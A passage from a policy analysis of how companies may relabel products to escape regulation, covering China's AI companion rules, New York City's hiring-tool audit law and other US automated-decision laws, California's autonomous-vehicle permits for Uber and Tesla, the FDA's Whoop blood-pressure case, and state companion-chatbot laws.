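There is little evidence that companies have relabeled AI companions as games, stories, tutors or assistants. The documented responses are mostly companies withdrawing their products, along with users moving to other apps.

In the nearest case, ByteDance has directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which ABC News describes as focused on building personalized AI characters and stories. "Stories" could be a gentler word for companions, but the move looks like the opposite of relabeling. ByteDance took characters out of a general assistant, where it was arguable whether the rules covered them, and sent users to an app built around chatting with characters. Article 2 plainly covers that kind of app if the chats are emotional and continue over time.

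Maoxiang also has tutors. Just Security cites a Beijing Daily investigation that found only four characters left in the app's mode for minors: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical-Chinese tutor. If they only teach, this is the kind of redesign the agencies wanted, because a child using that mode no longer has a virtual girlfriend. It would be relabeling if the physics teacher still behaved like a virtual girlfriend, but nothing in Just Security's account of the investigation suggests that. The weak point is getting children into the mode. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy of July 15, the platform "may" require age verification. Minors can also register with an adult's phone number or ID.

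Other companion apps stayed open. Several reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began requiring proof of identity, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Some users tried to recreate lost AI partners by uploading old conversations to other apps. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press she doubted the rules would hold back companion services much because tech companies were working on alternatives. Those alternatives may include relabeled companions, but she gave no example of one.

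A company that relabeled its service as an "interactive story" would escape only the newest rules. The service would still generate content for the public, so the 2023 measures and the duty to label AI-generated content would still apply. The CAC has also proposed rules on digital virtual humans, which 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, read as covering cases between a virtual image and a simulated personality. If adopted, these rules could apply to a companion that its maker presented as an animated idol.

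### Whether a new name can fool the regulator

The best reason to expect little relabeling in China is that regulators see many services before the public does and can have them removed quickly. A new label does little to protect a company from an official who has used the app, particularly when the test concerns how the app behaves. The company also has to deal with the same office the next time it files a model, so being caught relabeling could hurt it more than the fine.

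App stores add a second check. Article 25 requires them to verify the safety assessment and filing of any app that provides humanlike interaction, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Huawei's store had already added a special review of generative AI filings and content labels, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a CAC progress report on its national campaign against AI abuses.

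These measures seem to have worked on the largest companies, perhaps too well. Those companies gave up lawful products, including language tutors, because the boundary was unclear and the regulator was powerful. The measures probably work less well on everyone else.

Under the Measures, providers assess the safety of their own services. The provincial office reviews their reports on paper once a year and can inspect their premises if it considers this necessary. A provider that regards its service as education sends no report, and the office can order an assessment only if it notices the service. App stores can miss these services too, because an app submitted as a homework helper doesn't appear to need an assessment.

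The enforcement record suggests that regulators miss many violations at first. In June 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. The generative AI measures had been in force for almost two years, but the regulator acted only after the app was on the market. *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (TechNode, 2025) reported the same month that platforms had taken down about 2,700 noncompliant AI agents since late April, in a campaign whose targets included unregistered AI services.

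In 2026 the number was much higher. According to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026), Shanghai's office reported that between May 13 and June 26 it had directed 17 platforms to carry out reviews, and that they took more than 14,000 agents offline. Maynard translates these as user-built companion chatbots, but the Chinese term, 智能体, could also mean other kinds of agent. The removals didn't enforce the companion rules, which hadn't yet taken effect. Sina Finance's *上海开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动* (2026) lists the targets of the campaign's first phase as unfiled or unregistered models, weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated content.

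Xinhua reports a nearly identical number for the whole country, more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of the national campaign, which began in April. That figure includes websites and apps as well as agents. Shanghai can hardly account for nearly all of China's violations, so the two offices probably counted different things. Neither figure shows how many companions were removed.

The Shanghai figure suggests that prior approval can achieve little when users create the products. Officials can examine a model before launch, but not the thousands of characters and agents that people later build with it. Users don't need to mislead the regulator about a character's purpose, because nobody asks them to file the character. Since the withdrawals in July, this problem has been smaller on Doubao and Qwen, but it may be larger on the apps that took in their users.

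The hardest products to classify are those whose use changes without any relabeling. Just Security points out that a writing assistant can become a confidant and a study bot can become a friend. Both would have been outside the Measures at launch, and their makers may have described them honestly. A user who talks to one every night changes what it does, and only the provider's conversation logs would show the change. Under Article 2, the provider could then be offering sustained emotional interaction without having added a feature. If the regulator took that view, the general assistants that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent left running would be the largest companion services in China.

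## US rules on automated decisions and the claim that a human decides

Most American rules on automated decisions depend on how much an employer, bank or landlord relied on software when deciding about a person. Outsiders can't see that, whereas a Chinese official can open an app and see how it behaves. The American rules usually cover a tool if it makes a decision on a matter such as hiring, credit or housing, or if it influences the decision strongly enough. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that such rules in Colorado, Illinois and California apply based on how people use a system rather than how they build it.

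A company can therefore leave the category by saying that a person decides. An employer with a CV ranker can do this without renaming it or changing its code, by saying that its recruiters make up their own minds and consult the ranking for help. Sometimes that is true, and then the employer has probably done what lawmakers hoped. But if the recruiters interview whoever the ranker puts at the top, the employer has only relabeled the decision.

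### How much influence counts

The New York City Council passed the best-known of these laws, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 5, 2023. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may screen job applicants or candidates for promotion with such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

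The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed it in a 2023 rule. Under the rule, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" a decision only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that a person or other evidence has reached.

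The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, objected in *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that the city's first draft of this definition was narrower than the law. The objection still seems fair for the final rule. Suppose a firm gives the ranker's score 40 percent of the weight, a recruiter's rating 35 percent and a work sample 25 percent. The law covers the ranker. If the firm swaps the first two weights, the law no longer covers it, although most people would say that a score with 35 percent of the weight substantially assists the decision. On a literal reading, a firm could give two tools 30 percent each and an interview 40 percent, and need no audit for either tool.

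Few recruiters work with percentages, of course. They look at a score and a CV together, and nobody records which one persuaded them.

DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the audit requirement covers screening at any stage of hiring. An employer that uses software to discard half the applications therefore needs an audit even if a panel interviews everyone else and makes the final choice. The guidance excludes software that scans CV databases or invites people to apply, because someone who hasn't applied for a specific job isn't yet a candidate. The European Commission's draft guidelines would classify a similar sourcing tool as high-risk.

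The rule also applies only if a computer at least partly chooses which inputs matter and how much. A firm whose staff set the points by hand, say five for a degree and ten for experience, could apparently reject thousands of applicants automatically without an audit.

California has two relevant sets of rules, and they set different thresholds for coverage. In 2025 the state's privacy agency adopted regulations on technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. "Substantially" means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every recommendation doesn't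 meet these conditions. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that provision.

California's Civil Rights Council chose a wider definition for its employment rules, which have applied since October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or facilitates a human decision about one. The employment rules can therefore cover a company's CV ranker when the privacy rules don't. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes compliance as increasingly complex for employers who screen with AI.

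Colorado's legislature started with a broad test. Its 2024 AI Act covered a system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. A score worth 35 percent would easily have met that test. Like the EU, Colorado exempted narrow procedural tasks.

Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, and the AI developer xAI sued to stop it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. According to *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026), the attorney general had also promised not to enforce the Act that summer while the state prepared a replacement. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

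Colorado's new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the areas covered include employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, and the law applies only to tools that process personal data. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) considers the new duties lighter but the law's reach still broad. The old Act required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new one mostly requires notices, documentation and certain rights for consumers.

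The new test may not be much narrower than the old one. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a tool has material influence when it plays "a meaningful role" in the decision, and a score worth 35 percent presumably does. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general must adopt rules by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), but those rules are meant to clarify the disclosure duties, so companies may have to wait for a court to learn how much influence is material.

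### What 391 employers published

Only New York's law has been running long enough for anyone to study how employers respond. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether a diligent job seeker could find an employer's published bias audit and its notice to candidates. They drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

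Researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had published an audit.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other 95 percent were breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use any such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. Some might still have been looking for an auditor. Others might have completed an audit but kept it private or posted it where the students didn't look. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law, because only the employer knows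 whether the law covers it.

Consumer Reports followed up by emailing the employers, and 23 of the 26 that answered said that the law didn't apply to them. These answers are the best clue to what was going on, but they don't separate firms with no hiring software from firms that have it and say that their recruiters decide. Firms with something to hide might well have ignored the email.

Other findings point more directly to confusion about the law or to employers using the claim that a human decides to escape it. One employer published an audit behind a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. Several told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but the law also covers a tool whose score counts more than any other criterion. Another firm used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It avoided the law by changing its behavior,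 and it owed New York applicants no audit because it wasn't scoring them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 percent of white applicants advance and 35 percent of Black applicants do, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular result, but US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory impact, so a published audit can help someone sue. Among the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, breaking the law after accepting that it covered them.

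A later and larger collection of audits gives mixed evidence of selective publication. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers and vendors did publish unflattering numbers. But the researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap could be a sign of selective publication, but some of that software may only store applications, and a firm can switch off a scoring feature or ignore it.

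The law requires a new audit every year, so Gerchick and colleagues also looked for 2024 versions of the 25 reports from 2023. They found 13. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, decided that the law didn't cover it, or ignored the requirement.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same ones and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied on complaints to find violators, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls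 to its 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

These numbers are good evidence that the department missed violations, but weaker evidence about the claim that a human decides. According to DLA Piper, the 32 reviews concerned audits that companies had posted, and a company that posts an audit has usually conceded that the law applies. The 17 were potential problems that nobody had adjudicated. The 311 figure shows that the city would have lost many complaints, but not how many people had a valid one.

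Even when the hotline works, complaints are a poor way to catch firms that avoid the law by claiming that a human decides. A rejected applicant doesn't know that the firm's software gave her 41 out of 100, or how the recruiter weighed that score against her CV. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

To test an employer's claim that a human decides, a regulator would need records of the hiring process. Applicant tracking software commonly logs which applications a recruiter opened. If a firm received 600 applications and its recruiters opened only the 40 that its ranking software put first, the software in effect rejected the other 560, whatever the firm's policy on human judgment. Agreement between the recruiters and the software is weaker evidence that the software decided, since both may have identified the good candidates.

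The city may be moving toward this kind of check. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement, though their firm sells bias audits and has some interest in employers believing that. A more independent source, WilmerHale's November client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a department with a larger budget, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission.

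The department's legal powers are in some doubt. Wright and colleagues read Local Law 144 as giving it no authority to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale, discussing the city's consumer protection law, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but only in the context of that law. If that power extends to hiring tools, the department could subpoena the logs.

### Texas and the job advertisement

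Lawmakers who see employers use a narrow definition to avoid a rule will want a wider one. HB 1709, a broad bill that Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025, would have applied to companies that develop, distribute or use AI, except those that met a federal definition of small business. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, the bill's "material impact" test covered the many small choices that lead up to a decision as well as the decision itself.

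The second example, after the employer that advertises a vacancy on social media, is an employer that asks a language model to help draft a job description. That employer might also have needed an impact assessment and a risk management plan if the draft differed meaningfully from what the employer would have written alone. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a description that demands ten years of experience instead of five changes who can get the job.

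Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose use-based regulation in general and favor rules aimed at large AI companies, and they say only that these results are "conceivable". The advertiser in their example is a small business, which the bill would probably have exempted, but their point still holds for any larger employer.

The social media example is less trivial than it sounds, since people can't apply for a vacancy they never see, and the EU's high-risk list includes software that targets job advertisements. The Texas version is odd because the paperwork would have fallen on the employer, who can't inspect the platform's algorithm. Drafting a job description with a chatbot is closer to a trivial use, since the employer reads the text and every applicant sees the same one.

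Ball and Ramakrishnan count at least a dozen other states that considered bills on the same framework. Texas itself ended up passing a different law, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. It drops the decision test and prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. That spares both the employer with the job description and an employer whose ranker discriminates by accident.

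### Why neither width works well

The table applies each definition to three things that one employer might do. Courts haven't tested most of these readings.

| Rule | Software rejects everyone below a cut-off score | Recruiter gives the score 35 percent of the weight, less than her own rating | Chatbot drafts the job description |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
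| California, privacy rules | Covered | Not covered if she meets the conditions for a reviewer | Not covered |
| California, employment rules | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (repealed) | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Texas, HB 1709 (never passed) | Covered | Covered | Arguably covered |

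All six rules cover the first case, and employers have little room to dispute that. The middle column is harder, and most hiring software probably belongs there. When Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024, they knew of no vendor whose tool fully replaced human discretion in hiring, so a law that covered only replacement would have covered almost no hiring tools.

A legislature has to decide how much a tool must influence a decision before the law covers it. If it sets a high threshold, as New York's regulator did, many tools fall just below it, and an employer can move a tool below it by adjusting a weight or describing its recruiters' habits differently. Either change is easy to make, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence. If the legislature sets a low threshold, the employer's description matters much less, but many ordinary things also have enough influence to meet it, including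 the wording of an advertisement and the order in which an email program lists applications.

A law can exclude some trivial cases without raising its threshold. Colorado's new law and California's privacy rules apply only to tools that process personal data, so they cover a CV ranker but not a chatbot that drafts a job description. That limit wouldn't exclude social media advertisements, which depend on personal data, and California's privacy agency excludes advertising separately.

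A broad definition is also less of a burden when the duties are light. California's employment rules reach any tool that facilitates a decision, but they mostly apply discrimination law that already bound the employer, and add record-keeping. An employer with a harmless tool has little to do. HB 1709 combined a broad definition with an impact assessment for every use, and that combination made the job advertisement example absurd. But light duties may produce little evidence of whether a ranker is biased, which New York's audits were meant to provide.

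Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, without measuring its influence on the decision. Two employers with the same ranker would then have the same duties, no matter how they said they used the result or how their recruiters explained their reasoning. The rules would still exclude the chatbot and the job description.

This would close the loophole that New York left open, but it would also require audits from employers who really do ignore the scores, unless they turned the scores off. Vendors could design around the new rule, however. A language model can write a paragraph on each applicant that contains no number or recommendation but emphasizes one person's achievements and another's gaps in employment. An employer could argue that this is only a summary, but a recruiter with 600 applications would be able to tell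 from it whom to call.

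## Cars, health apps and chatbots that makers place in lighter categories

Car companies have argued that a human is driving, much as employers argue that a recruiter makes the decision. In California a company needs a special permit to run an autonomous vehicle but not a car that merely assists its driver, so the company benefits from having someone behind the wheel whom it can describe as driving. Similarly, the maker of a fitness band would rather sell a "general wellness" product than a medical device, and the maker of a chatbot would rather offer customer service or a game character than a companion.

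### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

A manufacturer needs approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can operate an autonomous vehicle on the state's roads. The state defines these vehicles by capability. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers, restates the definition in a proposed ruling, the *Track 1A Decision* (2026): a vehicle is autonomous if its technology can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. The state's Vehicle Code excludes lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and similar aids that can't drive without that control or monitoring.

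SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Tesla (2025) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a Level 2 system can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A person must take over on request at Level 3, but a Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over within its permitted area and conditions. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, describes California's permit requirement as applying to Levels 3, 4 and 5.

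A driving feature's SAE level depends on how its maker intended the person and the machine to divide the work, not on how well the feature drives. A feature that drives 500 miles without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who watches the road, while a much worse one is Level 4 if its maker designed it to drive with nobody watching. California's definition depends on what the technology can do, so the two tests can classify the same car differently.

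On December 14, 2016, Uber put a fleet of self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. People behind the wheel did part of the driving, and Uber argued that the cars couldn't drive continuously by themselves. *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (Reed, 2016) reports that Uber said the state had meant its testing rules for fully autonomous vehicles and compared its system to technology already on sale in ordinary cars. This was a reinterpretation of the rules, since Uber didn't change the cars and went on promoting them as "self-driving".

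The DMV ordered Uber the same day to "cease the operations" until it had a testing permit (Fortune, *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Uber continued for a week. The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 cars because, in the department's words quoted by KQED, "they were not properly marked as test vehicles", and invited Uber to apply for a permit. Uber took the cars off the road before any court ruled on its argument.

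Uber's argument that a driver's presence made its cars non-autonomous was weak. If that were true, California's permit for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board would have been pointless. Design intent also counted against Uber, because it was testing to develop a car that would eventually need no driver.

Uber later abandoned its own program after a fatal crash in Arizona and a lawsuit over trade secrets. In November 2026, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* that driverless tests for Uber's new robotaxi service had begun. Uber isn't on the California DMV's (2026) permit lists, but its technology partner Nuro is, with permission to test Lucid cars without a driver in two counties south of San Francisco.

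### Tesla's driver assistance and its ride service

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and navigate, but a driver must pay attention and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla classifies it as Level 2. In a further filing to the CPUC, Tesla (2026) quoted the Vehicle Code's exclusion to argue that cars with such systems are not autonomous vehicles. It took the same position before the DMV. According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla's lawyer said at a 2025 hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars need supervision.

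Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, with a trained driver in each car. By the end of October it had completed more than 40,000 rides and had used FSD at some point in almost all of them. It markets the service as a "robotaxi".

Legally, the service is closer to a limousine company than to a robotaxi operator. Tesla runs it under a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC. The CPUC told ABC7 News for *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* that the permit allows Tesla to carry the public in non-autonomous vehicles. Tesla also has a DMV permit, now in the name of Tesla Robotaxi LLC, to test autonomous vehicles with a driver. Tesla was not on the DMV's November 2026 lists of companies that may test without a driver or deploy autonomous vehicles commercially. The ride service is therefore lawful only if its cars don't count as autonomous.

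The classification also affects what the public can learn. Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless cars, must send the CPUC safety data, which the commission publishes every quarter. A senior CPUC official confirmed to Electrek (2026) that Tesla is "not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements". Electrek calls this a regulatory blind spot, which is fair at the state level, but Tesla must still report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. By October 2025 it had reported three from the service, and it said that FSD failures had caused none of them.

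Waymo asked the CPUC to make carriers obtain a passenger's consent before each ride with Level 2 automation, and to forbid them to call such a service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla agreed to give passengers notice but opposed both proposals. It argued that existing advertising law already covers misleading names, and that regulating names would exceed the commission's authority over autonomous vehicles. The second argument relies on Tesla's cars not being autonomous, though Tesla was using it to defend its freedom to call them robotaxis. The CPUC's proposed decision of September 2026 covers exemptions, airports and other matters but does not address the Level 2 question.

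California did act against the names Tesla gave the technology. Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021, and had claimed that the system was designed for trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not. An administrative law judge found the terms misleading and wrote that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

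The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty. Tesla would lose its dealer license for 30 days unless it addressed its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days. It had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing in time. The California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend the license. Tesla has still sued to overturn the ruling, claiming that the department wrongly labeled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

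The marketing case strengthened the label that matters for permits, which is that Tesla's cars are not autonomous, though people sometimes cite the case as a defeat for Tesla's labeling. The California DMV could find the advertisements false only because the cars were not autonomous. It compared the advertisements with the technology and made Tesla change the words, whereas an EU authority working out a product's intended purpose would count the advertisements as evidence of what the product is for.

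Tesla's category looks less secure if the technology improves. Since June 2025 it has run a service in Austin, Texas, that it describes as autonomous, and in December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the unsupervised version of FSD was "pretty much solved". If Tesla put software with that ability into its Bay Area cars, the wording of the exclusion would no longer cover them, even with a driver watching. But someone would have to establish what the software can do, and the lighter category exempts Tesla from some of the reporting that would help show it.

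New York has been more accommodating. In September 2026 the city's transportation department said that Tesla needed no permit for the Cybercabs it was running in Manhattan and Brooklyn, because it wasn't testing an "autonomous" system. Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, notes that Waymo had gone through a long approval process to test there. Cybercabs elsewhere carry passengers without a steering wheel, but those in New York have a wheel and a person in the driver's seat. This redesign seems to have kept them out of the regulated category, on much the same argument that Uber lost. However, the department's answer came from a spokesperson replying to a journalist, and a formal decision might go the other way.

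### Whoop's blood-pressure estimate

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must usually clear or approve such a device before anyone can sell it. Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also has a policy of leaving other low-risk "general wellness" products alone, including hardware such as fitness bands.

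The FDA considers more evidence to determine a product's intended use than the EU does to determine its intended purpose. Under FDA regulations, a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show intent.

In 2025 the wristband maker Whoop offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimated a user's systolic and diastolic pressure (the two numbers in a normal reading) once a day. According to SGB Media, Whoop trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions. The company placed the feature in the wellness category and argued that the lifestyle exclusion covered it. In a disclaimer quoted by The FDA Group, Whoop told users that the feature "is not a medical device".

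The FDA rejected this in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of July 14, mainly because of what the product outputs. The agency considered a blood-pressure reading "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so it treated a product designed to give one as intended for diagnosis, whatever the maker writes. It had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices although their labels never mentioned diagnosis.

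The agency also cited how Whoop presented the feature. Whoop showed the result on a green, yellow and orange gauge, which suggests a target range, and wrote that higher blood pressure might indicate poor sleep. Its website promised "medical-grade" insights, and the band was called the MG, short for medical grade according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The FDA also knew that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, and took this as proof that the disclaimers weren't working.

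Even if Whoop's blood pressure feature had counted as a wellness product, it would have failed the low-risk condition. The FDA worried that a falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then put off treatment and have a stroke. The agency didn't say Whoop's estimates were inaccurate.

Whoop refused to switch the feature off, and the FDA then revised its wellness guidance on January 6, 2026. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the policy now expressly includes noninvasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, provided, among other conditions, that the outputs are only for wellness and don't substitute for an authorized device. Covington (2026) lists several permitted examples, including a product that shows blood pressure beside sleep data and pulse rate without referring to a disease.

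The FDA closed the case in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) of June 17, citing the new guidance and unspecified changes to the product and its labeling. It said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", so a further modification could reopen the matter. It did not concede that the feature had never been a device.

The 2025 letter and the 2026 guidance are hard to reconcile. If a blood-pressure reading is inherently diagnostic, leaving out the word "hypertension" shouldn't matter, because a user with high blood pressure can still be wrongly reassured by the number. The best defense of the new policy is that many people want this information for ordinary reasons, and the old policy forced fitness-band makers through a process designed for clinical equipment. But the maker's description now decides much more than it did in 2025.

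The guidance still rules out wellness status for products intended for "screening, diagnosis, monitoring, alerting, or management" of a disease, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. Covington also notes that a glucose sensor with tiny needles is not low-risk even if its maker makes only wellness claims. To qualify, the maker would have to remove the needles.

### Chatbots sold as wellness and used as therapy

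Chatbots are harder to fit into these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products, and that developers and consumers aren't always sure when such products count as devices.

The lifestyle exclusion plausibly covers a chatbot sold as a coach for stress and sleep. If the maker advertises the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, it is probably a medical device. The case is harder when the maker never mentions depression but a user with depression talks to the stress coach every night as though it were a therapist.

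The Whoop case is of limited use here. The FDA used evidence of what customers did to discredit the disclaimers, but it inferred Whoop's intent mainly from the feature's design. A chatbot has no fixed output like a blood-pressure reading, and how much a conversation resembles therapy depends largely on what the user types. The FDA would have a better case against a chatbot with a built-in depression questionnaire that returns a score, since that looks like screening.

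The FDA may not be eager to try. When it published separate guidance on support tools in January 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said of services that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He was talking about inaccurate answers, not therapy, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the agency would do about the stress coach.

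### Exclusions for customer service, games and speakers

The same stress coach might be a companion under state law. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to make disclosures and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* covers an AI system that gives humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that, for chatbots the law doesn't exclude, purpose does not determine whether it applies. Calling a companion a coach therefore does little by itself to avoid the law.

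The exclusions are where a label could help. An earlier version of the bill, summarized in a California Assembly analysis, excluded only bots used for customer service. The final law has three broader exclusions:

- bots used *only* for customer service, a company's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that are limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or unrelated topics
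- stand-alone consumer devices, such as voice-controlled speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or tend to elicit emotional responses.

The game exclusion is the hardest to claim falsely, because anyone can test it by trying to talk to the character about something else. A maker that relabels a romantic companion as a game would have to stop it from discussing nearly everything its users came for, which is what lawmakers wanted. Honest game studios could also have trouble qualifying, because language models don't follow restrictions perfectly. If a player can coax a character into a conversation about self-harm, the character arguably doesn't meet the requirement that it "cannot" discuss the subject.

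The first exclusion depends on the words "used only", but the law does not specify whose use counts. If only the company's use counts, a shop's help bot stays excluded even when a customer confides in it every evening. If the customer's use also counts, those conversations end the exclusion even though the shop has changed nothing. China's measures resolve a similar problem by dropping their exclusions whenever there is sustained emotional interaction.

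New York enacted its law on companion chatbots earlier in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader, because New York's refers to a chatbot's ability to remember the user's history and to prompt the user unasked. A maker might leave New York's category by removing those features, though a companion that forgets its user is a worse product. New York excludes bots that a business uses solely for customer service or internally, as well as systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. Advertising can therefore help a product qualify for the last exclusion, as long as its design matches.

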